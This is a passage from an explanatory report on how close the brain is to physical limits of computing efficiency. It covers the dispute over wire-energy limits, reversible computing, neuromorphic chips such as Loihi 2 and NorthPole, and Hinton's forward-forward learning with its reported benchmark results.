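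This is the least settled part of the dispute. Settling it would require finding out how much of a synapse's activity the brain needs, which can't be derived from thermodynamics.

### Do wires have a minimum cost?

Wiring takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with an energy of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. Each tile passes its bit to the next and then erases it, which uses that same amount of energy. A bit that travels a millimetre crosses a million tiles, using about 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Wires on real chips use energy in the same range, which Cannell takes as strong support for the model.

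He applies the model to the brain's fibres, which would stretch for about a million kilometres end to end. If they carry an average of 10 bits per second, reliable signalling takes about 1 watt. Together with his minimum for the synapses, this gives 1.1 to 1.7 watts. The brain's 20 watts is 12 to 19 times as much, which is roughly the factor of ten he claims. (He uses 10 watts for the brain, which makes it look twice as good.)

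The energy needed to send signals along wires also explains why he expects efficient computers to keep memory beside the circuits that compute. By his figures, fetching one 8-bit weight from a centimetre away takes about 10^-11 joules, so fetching 10^14 weights per second would use around a kilowatt, not counting the arithmetic. The brain sends only the neurons' output over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

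This argument for computing in memory depends only on real wires using a lot of energy, not on the tile model. The model itself has serious problems. A bit can be moved without being erased, and DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive that drifts through space with all its data without using any energy. An electrical wire also doesn't behave like a row of separate bits. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, points out in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises smoothly, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. Neighbouring stretches never hold different values, so there is nothing to erase along the way.

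Byrnes has another explanation for why chips match Cannell's figure. At half a volt, an ordinary wire loses about 25 femtojoules per millimetre at each switch through its capacitance alone. Transistors need the half volt, as the 60-millivolt rule for leakage implies, but the wire itself could carry a signal clearly above the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Since the loss depends on the square of the voltage, chips use roughly 500,000 times as much energy on their wires as the wires require.

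Engineers could in principle recover most of this by putting a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or by replacing transistors with switches that respond to about a millivolt. One candidate is a microscopic lever that makes physical contact and carries hundreds of electron charges, so that a small voltage moves it reliably. Byrnes thinks at least some of these methods are physically sound, and a few have worked in the laboratory. He doubts they will reach commercial chips soon, because a manufacturer would have to make billions of them cheaply alongside everything else on a chip.

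The prize for checking Cannell's technical claims led to a direct counterexample. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised the prize and offered $250 for contributions that moved the debate forward, whichever side they supported. Ege Erdil, one of the winners, suggested testing the supposed limit on a long cable. Another winner, who writes as spxtr, did the calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses about nine tenths of the power as heat and can carry at most about 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest figure from the tile model.

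Cannell later said he regretted the word "fundamental" and restated the claim as a trade-off between size and energy, since the cable is over two centimetres thick and can't fit between two transistors. But even the brain seems to use less energy than his original figure. He cites an estimate that long fibres with a fatty insulating sheath use about 5 x 10^-21 joules per nanometre for each spike, about a twentieth of his figure for a reliable bit.

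According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the contest drew more than 100 detailed comments, and Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes won $150 each, with Cannell paying part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's views to give a talk on them, but he became much more sceptical. He concluded that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman, so the result isn't an expert verdict. However, the cable calculation is easy to check, and it refutes a general minimum for wires.

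### Could a smaller brain save energy?

If wiring uses most of a computer's energy, a smaller computer with shorter wires should use less. Cannell estimates that physics would allow a brain to be about a tenth of its present width, or perhaps less, but argues that it would overheat. Using the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates, he calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, running at the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium.

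That law gives the temperature of an object that loses heat only by radiation, but blood flowing through the brain cools it. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post noted that the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than its blood, so colder or faster coolant could carry away far more heat. The same calculation fails for chips. An H100's processor gives off about 0.9 watts per square millimetre and would settle at about 2,000 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation, but in a data centre it stays below the boiling point of water.

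Cannell knew that brains and chips both rely on active cooling, but replied that a given flow of coolant can remove only so much heat from a small volume. This limit constrains the design and is probably one reason the brain is the size it is. It does not show that an engineered brain would have to be as large, because engineers can use pumps and refrigerants that evolution never had.

### Which computers does the limit cover?

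By the end of the debate, the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits as they go and send signals along ordinary wires, and that he should say "limits for conventional computation" in future. DaemonicSigil granted that engineering limits might be much tighter than thermodynamic ones, but thought it misleading to present them as thermodynamics. Appeals to thermodynamics are persuasive because its laws have survived every revolution in physics, and nobody is as confident that superconducting wires will stay impractical.

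Most of the disagreement comes from comparing the brain with different kinds of computer. The brain is at least hundreds of thousands of times less efficient than the best computer that physics allows. It does well compared with the kinds of switches and wires that engineers can manufacture today, and Cannell's factor of 10 or 20 is plausible if synapses need high precision.

Byrnes's millivolt switches would go far below Cannell's limit, even though they count as "conventional" by his definition because they would send signals along ordinary metal wires and erase bits like any other chip. Optical links could also help a little. One commenter cited a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, that describes a possible path to optical links within a chip at one femtojoule per bit. By Cannell's own figures, such a link would use less energy than any wire longer than 6 to 60 micrometres.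 He guessed that replacing the wires longer than about 100 micrometres might halve the energy used by the wiring.

Cannell's strongest remaining point is about how long a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would take. He says the whole industry took 40 years to make an improvement of about that size, from Intel's 286 processor of the 1980s to a recent gaming GPU. Whether an advanced AI could do it faster is a question about AI takeoff, not about how close the brain is to physical limits.

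Energy use is also only one measure of a computer. Byrnes says in the prize discussion that if an AI matched a person's abilities but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage.

### Computing without erasing

The only known way to get below the Landauer limit is to avoid erasing bits. Ordinary logic gates erase them constantly. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, one such gate leaves bit a unchanged and flips bit b only if a is 1. Applying it again restores both bits.

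A longer calculation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and deleting them would generate heat again. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to return the intermediate results to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires memory for the intermediate results, although more elaborate versions use less memory by repeating more of the work.

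The circuits must also recover the energy in their signals. A normal chip connects a wire straight to a fixed voltage, and half the energy supplied turns into heat in the wire's resistance. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, much longer than the product of resistance R and capacitance C, the heat is only about

E = (RC/t) CV²

If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual ½CV². The supply can later recover the stored energy by lowering its voltage just as gradually. A resonator, the electrical equivalent of a pendulum, can hold that energy until the next cycle.

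Saving energy this way takes time. A circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much heat per step, but ten times as many circuits are needed to do the same work per second. Transistors also leak current for longer during each slow step, so beyond some point slowing down further wastes energy.

Cannell lists further drawbacks of reversible computers in the prize discussion. A conventional gate restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which produces heat. In a reversible computer, small errors build up, and correcting them means erasing information about what went wrong. The machine therefore needs very quiet conditions, and he expects it to be large. He accepts that reversible computers could eventually beat the brain on energy, but doubts they will matter soon.

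If reversible computers succeed, hardware will become less like biology. The brain discards energy with every spike and tolerates a lot of noise, whereas a reversible computer has to be more exact than today's chips. Cannell's prediction that efficient computers will become brain-like therefore holds only as long as computers keep erasing bits.

For decades, very few people worked on reversible computing. Frank helped to build small reversible processors at MIT in the 1990s, and in 2024 he joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that wants to sell reversible chips. In 2025 Vaire reported that a test chip made with ordinary silicon transistors had used an on-chip resonator to recover part of the energy in its circuits. The company has talked of an eventual 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, perhaps ten to fifteen years away. A chip that recovers some energy is much easier to build than a processor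 that runs AI models on less energy than a GPU, counting the power for its resonators and controls. Frank wrote in the discussion of erasure that much work remains before anyone can show these ideas to be practical, and that this won't happen until many more people work on them.

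## What have chips modelled on the brain achieved?

Designers of neuromorphic chips have been trying since the 1980s to make hardware more like the brain, whereas reversible chips would make it less so. Neuromorphic chips have made large gains on some narrow tasks, mainly those in which nothing happens most of the time. For language models, the strongest results come from a chip that keeps memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does, but doesn't use spikes.

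### One pulse through a spiking chip

A digital spiking chip consists of many small cores. Each core has its own memory, which holds the current state of many neurons and the strengths of the synapses that lead to them. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to every core that holds any of the neurons it connects to. The message contains little more than the address of the neuron that fired.

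Suppose one target is neuron B, with a threshold of 1. B's core looks up the synapse from A, finds a strength of 0.4 and adds this to B's running total. If the total was 0.7, it is now 1.1, so the core resets it to zero and sends out B's address. If the total was 0.5, it rises to 0.9 and starts to leak away, and B sends nothing.

The chip therefore works mainly when messages arrive. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* contrasts this with a GPU, which multiplies and adds long lists of numbers even when many are zero. If every neuron in a layer of 1,000 is connected to every neuron in a second layer of 1,000, a GPU performs a million multiplications per step. The spiking chip performs 20,000 additions if only 20 neurons in the first layer fire.

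Each of those additions uses more energy than a multiplication on a GPU, though, because the core has to receive a message, look up an address, and fetch and rewrite a total. A GPU spreads such overhead over many multiplications. If an addition on the spiking chip takes ten times as much energy as a multiplication on the GPU (an invented figure), the spiking chip uses a fifth of the GPU's energy when 2% of the neurons fire, the same amount at 10%, and five times as much at 50%.

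Most of today's neural networks are dense, meaning that a large share of their units send a number at every step. Spikes are also a poor way to send numbers. Every spike is the same size, so a neuron has to convey a value by how many spikes it sends or when it sends them. Sending the number 255 as a count takes 255 spikes, but eight wires that each carry a 0 or a 1 can send it with at most eight changes of voltage. A single spike could also convey the number by its timing, but the receiver might have to wait through 256 time slots for it.

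### Chips without spikes

People also use "neuromorphic" for analog in-memory arrays, which work quite differently. These arrays store weights as conductances and add up currents on shared wires. The rest of the computer is usually digital, so converters turn numbers into voltages at one edge of the array and currents back into numbers at another. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications at once and needs only 256 output conversions. A larger array performs more multiplications per conversion, but it also collects more noise, and its converters have to distinguish finer differences.

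Some of these arrays use phase-change materials. Electrical pulses gradually turn such a material from a glassy state into a crystal. This changes its conductance, so a partly crystallized device can store a weight. Scientific American describes an IBM device that used the same effect to imitate a neuron. Its conductance jumped once enough pulses had accumulated.

NeuRRAM, an in-memory chip from 2022, stores its weights in another new memory material. Patringenaru (2025), in *Unlocking the Brain’s Secret*, calls it twice as energy-efficient as the state of the art and as accurate as digital chips. Its designers compared its efficiency with that of other in-memory chips, not GPUs, and tested it on small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and spoken commands.

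Other engineers put memory beside the arithmetic circuits but keep both digital. Such a chip needs no analog converters and can run ordinary neural networks. IBM's NorthPole is the best-known example.

### From Mead to Hala Point

Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, set out the original programme in a 1990 paper, *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. A transistor held just below its threshold passes a tiny current that depends exponentially on voltage, much as the flow of ions through a nerve cell's membrane does. Mead wanted to compute with this physics directly, and to let circuits adapt to the differences between their parts. He estimated that the brain was ten million times as efficient as the best digital technology he could imagine. He credited the brain with about 10^16 operations per joule, which put the digital limit at about a billion. Mead badly underestimated digital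 chips, since an H100 performs over a thousand times that many operations per joule.

IBM's TrueNorth (2014) was digital but still used spikes. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and it picked out people and vehicles in video on about 70 milliwatts. Its designers reported 46 billion synaptic operations per joule. That is about five times the number of multiplications and additions Nvidia's K20X (2012) could do per joule, though the K20X worked with 32-bit numbers and TrueNorth with one-bit spikes. By 2016, the IBM team had come close to the accuracy of the best conventional networks on several sets of small images and sound recordings.

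Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester used ordinary small processors instead. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, he led the development of the million-core SpiNNaker1 machine and then developed SpiNNaker2 with TU Dresden. The processors simulate neurons in software and exchange spikes as tiny packets, which makes the machines flexible tools for brain research. SpiNNaker2 also has circuits for dense arithmetic, so it can run conventional networks. In 2023 a team that included its designers ran a small language model on it. The model matched an LSTM, a type of neural network. Transformers, which current language models use, had already displaced LSTMs.

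Intel released Loihi 2 in 2021, and in 2024 it combined 1,152 of the chips into Hala Point, a system with up to a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel claimed more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. According to its notes on the test, the network received random noise as input, nine tenths of its connections were missing, and about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. Hala Point could therefore skip about 99 of every 100 multiplications that a dense network would need. The test shows how much sparsity can save, but the network wasn't performing a useful task.

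TechTarget reports a study in which Loihi 2 combined signals from several sensors using a hundredth of the energy an ordinary processor used and a thirtieth of what a GPU used. In another test, from 2025, a neuromorphic chip used 99.5% less energy than Nvidia's GTX 1080 to classify images with a simple model. That is a 200-fold gain, but the GTX 1080 is a gaming card from 2016. If GPU efficiency has risen 40% a year since then, the gain over a 2025 GPU would be about tenfold.

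A newer chip, modelled on the cerebellum, is even better suited to its task of monitoring heartbeats. It ignores routine input and responds only to unexpected events, according to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* (2026). Most heartbeats are normal, so the chip would have little to process most of the time. In simulated tests with heart recordings, it flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat, twice as fast as conventional AI systems.

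### A language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's chip. The model's main weights take only three values (negative, zero and positive), so the chip adds, subtracts or skips instead of multiplying. A transformer looks back over all the earlier text for each token it writes, but this model keeps a running summary of fixed size. Loihi's neurons are well suited to storing that summary because they hold their state from one step to the next. In this model, the neurons exchange 16-bit numbers instead of one-bit spikes.

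The model generated 41.5 tokens per second, using 0.4 joules per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and cameras, generated about 14 tokens per second and used about twice as much energy per token. The Jetson ran its models with 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers would probably have saved energy there too. Abreu and colleagues also left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

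The model isn't very capable. It averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%. A comparable transformer scored 41.1%, and Qwen with 500 million weights, one of the models on the Jetson, scored 51.1%. The 39.8% score comes from a GPU simulation of the adapted model, and the simulation closely matched the chip's behaviour.

Abreu and colleagues report a much larger advantage over an H100, on which a transformer of the same size used about 14 times as much energy per token. But their H100 generated only 22 tokens per second. In a test by IBM, an H100 generated 406 tokens per second for a single user with a model eight times as large. Slow software probably held back the H100 in Abreu and colleagues' test, so the 14-fold gain is weak evidence of better hardware.

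The full system also used more energy than the team had estimated. Based on measurements from one chip, the team expected the whole model to use 0.06 joules per token, but the 24 chips together used nearly seven times that. Each chip holds one block of the network, so when the model generates text, one chip works while the other 23 are idle but still draw power. Abreu and colleagues expect to remove much of this excess.

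### NorthPole

The group that built TrueNorth also built NorthPole, which IBM says runs about 4,000 times as fast as TrueNorth, according to Maginative's *IBM Unveils NorthPole, A Breakthrough AI Chip Architecture Enabling Massive Efficiency Gains*. NorthPole uses no spikes and holds all the weights of a network in 192 megabytes of memory spread across its 256 cores. NAND Research (2023) reports that it was 25 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100 in image recognition. The V100 dates from 2017 but was made with a similar manufacturing process, so much of the gain comes from NorthPole's design.

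Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) then ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards (*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*). They report 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. But the H100 was serving one user and NorthPole 28, so most of this gain comes from batching. When the H100 served 16 users, NorthPole's advantage fell to about nine times. The L4, a low-power GPU from 2023, came within a factor of 2.2 when it served 64 users, though each of them waited 46 milliseconds per token, compared with one on NorthPole. The team measured NorthPole's power but used a fixed figure for each GPU, whatever its load, which may make the GPUs look less efficient than they were.

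Those figures cover only the cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a complete system of 84 cards in six servers, which ran an 8-billion-weight model for 28 users. It drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 10,000 tokens per second, using roughly one joule per token. The cards drew 50 watts each, so more than half of the power went to the servers and fans.

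NorthPole's one joule per token is not especially low. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, a B200 chip serving 512 chats used 0.15 joules per token with a model four times as large. Including the rest of its server would bring that to only about a quarter of NorthPole's figure. However, the B200 is a much newer chip and needs those hundreds of users to reach its best efficiency. NorthPole's advantage is its speed of over 350 tokens per second for each user.

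It also needs a lot of silicon. The 84 chips have about 80 times the area of an H100's processor, yet one H100 can hold the same model in its external memory. DeBole and colleagues estimate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. Longer texts also use up the chips' scarce memory, so doubling their length cuts the number of users from 28 to 14.

### The chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

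In July 2026, a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported an analog in-memory chip up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100. The chip maps the folded surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, for medical imaging, although Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes it sound like an artificial brain.

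The method starts from a simple closed surface and moves its points in small steps until they fit the folds. A neural network calculates how each point should move. After each step, the computer estimates the error, and if it is too large, tries again with a shorter step. A GPU has to finish one step before it can start the next, so many of its arithmetic circuits are probably idle.

The conductance of a phase-change device drifts after it has been set, which is normally a problem because the stored weights become inaccurate. The new chip's designers learned to control this drift and used it in place of some of the digital circuits that would otherwise search for the right step length.

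One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, and Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that a whole surface takes less than half a second. According to the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the comparison with the A100 rests on "hardware measurements and simulations", so the team did not time a complete physical system. The 50-fold to 478-fold gain is in speed, not energy. Compared with chips designed for the same kind of calculation, the system was only 4 to 36 times faster, and it used 12 to 25 times less power. These results are still impressive for a 40-nanometre process, but they give no reason to expect similar gains on a language model.

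| Chip and task | Compared with | Reported gain | Accuracy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, writing text (Abreu and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano, 2023 | 3x speed, half the energy | 39.8%, against 51.1% for Qwen | Chips, without input and output layers |
| NorthPole, 3-billion-weight model (Appuswamy and colleagues) | H100, 2022 | 72.7x tokens per joule | 29% of programming tasks, against 30% | Cards only; 28 users against one |
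| The same | L4, 2023 | 2.2x tokens per joule | The same | Cards only; 28 users against 64 |
| NorthPole, 8-billion-weight model (DeBole and colleagues) | No other chip | About 1 joule per token | 56.8, against 56.4 for the original model | Whole system |
| Phase-change chip, mapping the cortex (Peking University) | A100, 2020 | 50–478x speed | Did well on two measures of surface error | Measurements and simulations |

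### Boahen and Etienne-Cummings against LeCun and Dally

Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* reports a debate between four engineers about the prospects of neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. Kwabena Boahen of Stanford and Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins argued for them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Bill Dally of Nvidia urged caution.

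Dally argued that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers, and that neuromorphic systems would mainly be useful for simulating biology. Etienne-Cummings held that the information in a nervous system lies in the intervals between spikes, so a fair comparison has to include time. He expected spiking chips to be important in prosthetics and other devices that connect computers to the body. LeCun pointed out that the analog electronics are very hard to build and integrate, but he could imagine a neuromorphic accelerator in augmented-reality glasses. So the two sides agreed on several specialised uses and disagreed mostly about large computers.

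Boahen's case for large computers depends on stacking circuits in three dimensions, which shortens the wires but traps heat. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, he proposed reducing the heat by having each layer send fewer signals. If each of 100 layers sends a hundredth as many signals as a single busy layer, the stack gives off about as much heat as that one layer, ignoring leakage. Each signal then has to carry more information. Boahen noted that a short stretch of dendrite can respond to spikes that arrive along it in a certain order, and he suggested a transistor with a row of gates that would do the same.

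If five of 1,000 wires each carry one pulse, the choice of wires and the order of the pulses allow about 10^15 different messages, or 50 bits. A 50-bit message in ordinary binary code contains 25 ones on average, so the ordered code sends a fifth as many pulses. But it needs 20 times as many wires and a network that can learn from sequences. Boahen supported the idea with a computer model of a dendrite and a conceptual design for the device, which are still far from a chip that runs AI.

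The share of the audience that saw neuromorphic systems as the future of high-performance computing rose from 46% to 56% during the debate. A journal of neuromorphic engineering sponsored the event, so the audience may have been unusually sympathetic.

Dhireesha Kudithipudi and 22 colleagues addressed the problem of scale in a *Nature* review in January 2025. By Patringenaru's account, they expect different applications to use different hardware instead of one solution. They particularly stress sparsity, noting that a developing brain forms a great many connections and then prunes most of them. They also call for programming languages that are easier to use. Furber, a co-author, told GEN that the technology was "poised to emerge into full-scale commercial use". Many of the group build such systems, and engineers have had similar hopes before.

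### Unsuitable, or unlucky?

Neuromorphic chips have a tiny share of the AI market. One explanation is that they are worse at running the networks people want. TechTarget finds no compelling high-volume application in which neuromorphic computing beats the alternatives. Spiking networks are also hard to train. Standard training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, but in a spiking network a small change usually leaves the spikes unchanged, and occasionally adds or removes one abruptly. Engineers can smooth over this jump during training, with some loss of accuracy. They can also use rules taken from biology, such as strengthening a synapse if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, but these rules alone have not produced leading results on large problems.

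Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered another explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were once at a disadvantage for this reason. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but it became dominant only after they began to use GPUs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a few GPUs. On this view, today's dense networks are popular partly because GPUs run them well, and we should expect a spiking chip to run them badly.

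The model on Loihi 2 gives Hooker's account some support. On an H100 GPU, it generated text only about 60% as fast as a transformer of the same size, although it read 16,000-token prompts 40% faster. Its slow generation would have given a researcher with only GPUs little reason to pursue it. Ordinary computers also make it hard to take advantage of weights that are zero. About 35% of the model's main weights are zero, but listing the positions of the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing every weight.

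The hardware lottery can't fully explain why spiking networks have been neglected. Researchers can simulate a spiking network on a GPU, and if it learned better than a transformer, they would see this in its accuracy even if it ran slowly. Hooker could reply that slow experiments are few and small, so researchers may not have found the best spiking networks yet. But large GPUs have no advantage in battery-powered sensors, and spiking chips have not taken over that market either. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* (2025) finds that progress in the field mainly helps brain research and the development of sensors. Spikes are probably rare in language models more because they suit the task poorly than because of bad luck. The lottery seems to better explain the neglect of networks with a running memory, which might have received more attention if chips like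 Loihi had been common.

### What ordinary chips now share with brains

Mainstream AI chips have acquired several brain-like features without using spikes. They work with short, imprecise numbers, do thousands of operations in parallel and keep more of their memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Some AI models are also sparsely active, as the brain is. In a "mixture of experts", a small network selects which parts of the model handle each token, and the rest stay inactive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for any one token. This sparsity suits GPUs because it switches whole blocks of millions of weights on or off instead of single neurons.

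IBM's engineers give different accounts of how much the brain influenced their NorthPole chip. In slides, Akopyan (2024) lists "brain-inspired low precision" among its design principles and attributes the position of its memory to the brain's example. But Modha (2025), the chip's chief designer, says in *PNAS*, "We are driven not so much by neuroscience", and gives more weight to mathematics.

Ordinary engineering explains most of the resemblance between mainstream chips and the brain. Nvidia adopted shorter number formats because they need far less circuitry. By the late 1960s, IBM was selling computers with a small, fast memory close to the processor because the main memory was too slow. Mixtures of experts were introduced in 1991 to stop different parts of a task from interfering with one another during training. Biology had more influence on the programs that these chips run. Warren McCulloch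 and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on nerve cells in 1943, and the networks that made GPUs popular for AI in 2012 descend from a design that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual system of cats.

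## What would computers gain and lose if programs could not be copied?

A trained neural network can be copied from one GPU to another, unlike what a brain has learned. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, asked in his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* whether computers should give up this ability. He called the idea mortal computation because what such a computer learns dies with it.

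### What it takes to make chips behave identically

Two transistors from the same factory are never quite the same. One might switch on at 0.30 volts and its neighbour at 0.33. Digital designers keep these differences from affecting the result by using voltages large enough that every transistor is clearly on or off. This margin uses a good deal of energy. In return, as Kleiner (2024) explains in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, all processors of a given type carry out the same basic instructions, so a program built from those instructions runs on any of them.

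*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) argues that a computer must follow instructions exactly when people tell it precisely what to do, but that a computer that learns could manage without this exactness. An analog device could run on very little power. It would also need less precise manufacturing, because training could adapt it to its irregular parts.

Suppose a weight set to 0.50 acts like 0.46 on one device and 0.55 on another. Training would give the first device a slightly higher setting and the second a lower one, and both might work well. But a setting copied from one to the other would be off by about a fifth, and similar errors in millions of other weights could ruin the output. Kleiner quotes Hinton as saying that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

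Copying such a device is physically possible. Kleiner considers one reading in which a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outsider knows in full. With enough measurements, an engineer could correct the settings for a new device. Makers of analog in-memory arrays do something similar when they check and adjust each stored conductance. How mortal a computer is therefore depends on how irregular its parts are and how hard they are to measure.

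Nvidia's tensor cores and IBM's NorthPole both saved a great deal of energy and still run copied networks, so *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) goes too far in claiming that hardware can become more efficient only by using its natural physics instead of imitating a calculation digitally. The case for mortal computation has to rest on the energy it could save beyond such improvements.

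### Why backpropagation needs a model of the hardware

Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how each weight affects the error. Take a network with one unit in each of two layers. The first multiplies an input x by a weight w₁ and applies a response curve f, and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is y = w₂f(w₁x). A small change in w₁ changes the output at the rate

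dy/dw₁ = w₂ · f′(w₁x) · x

where f′ is the slope of the response curve. To adjust w₁, the computer has to know w₂ and the slope, and each further layer adds another weight and another slope to the product.

A digital computer has all these numbers in memory, but nobody knows them exactly on an irregular analog device. If a model of the device overstates the slope by 10% at each of 20 layers, the calculated effect of a weight below them is nearly seven times too large. If the model gets a sign wrong, training moves the weight in the wrong direction.

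An engineer could instead change one weight slightly and measure how the error changes. This needs no model, but Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. At a microsecond per trial, testing a billion weights once would take about 17 minutes, and training would require many thousands of these rounds. Changing all the weights at once is much quicker but gives a noisier estimate.

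### Forward-forward learning, step by step

Hinton's forward-forward method trains each layer separately, so it needs no backward calculation through the whole network. For recognising handwritten digits, it works like this:

1. Combine an image of a 7 with the label "7" to make a positive example, and with a wrong label, such as "3", to make a negative one.
2. Pass an example through the first layer and add up the squares of its units' outputs. Hinton calls this sum the layer's goodness, G. Outputs of 1, 2 and 0 give a goodness of 5.
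3. Compare G with a threshold θ. The estimated probability that the example is positive is p = 1/(1 + e^(θ−G)). With a threshold of 4, p is 0.73.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the goodness of positive examples and lower that of negative ones. For an active unit with output h, a weight on input x changes in proportion to (1 − p)hx after a positive example and −phx after a negative one.
5. Rescale the layer's outputs to a standard overall size, so that the next layer can't simply read off their goodness, and repeat the procedure there.
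6. To classify a new image, try all ten labels and choose the one with the highest total goodness.

The adjustment in step 4 uses only quantities from within the layer, so an unknown physical process could sit between two layers without disrupting training. Engineers still need to know roughly how a unit responds to its own weights, so the rule reduces the need for a model of the hardware but doesn't remove it.

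### How well does it work?

Recent versions do fairly well on small images. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 63.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and 69.7% in its best setting, compared with 70.7% for backpropagation. On the larger images of ImageNet-100, Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) reached 73.0% in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, about 15 points behind backpropagation. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) reached 51.6% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with about 60% for a network trained with backpropagation in 2012.

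How close these results look to backpropagation depends on which backpropagation score is used for comparison. Jiang and colleagues say that a hybrid of their method matches backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet at 54.5%, but the CIFAR-100 paper reports 61.8% for backpropagation on the same images. Many recent versions also depart from Hinton's rule by training each layer to predict the correct class. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) tested several versions closer to the original on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Those versions scored 31–42%, while backpropagation scored 95–96%.

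The gap is largest in language. Wu and colleagues trained small transformers and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 28 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Weights (millions) | Backpropagation | Forward-forward | Each layer trained to predict the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 138 | 516 | 166 |
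| 16 | 68 | 313 | 84 |
| 30 | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 | 28 | 258 | 42 |

Forward-forward learning did not improve in the last step, even though both the model and its training text more than doubled in size. Its perplexity went from 3.7 to 9.2 times that of backpropagation. All these models are tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from them exactly what would happen with billions of weights, but the gap widened as the models grew.

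Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. All the layers change at once, so each has to learn from shifting inputs. Deeper layers also come to respond to different inputs in nearly the same way, which leaves them less to learn from. A direct experiment is more convincing than the proofs, whose assumptions are most plausible near the start of training. In a 12-layer image network, accuracy was 53% when every layer learned separately, 76% when the layers shared error signals within two blocks of six, and 79% when all twelve shared them. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%.

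Jiang and colleagues take advantage of this with a hybrid that uses backpropagation within blocks of four layers. It comes within 3.6 points of full backpropagation on ImageNet-100 and nearly halves peak memory. On analog hardware, though, engineers would again need a model of the layers inside each block.

### Training with the device in the loop

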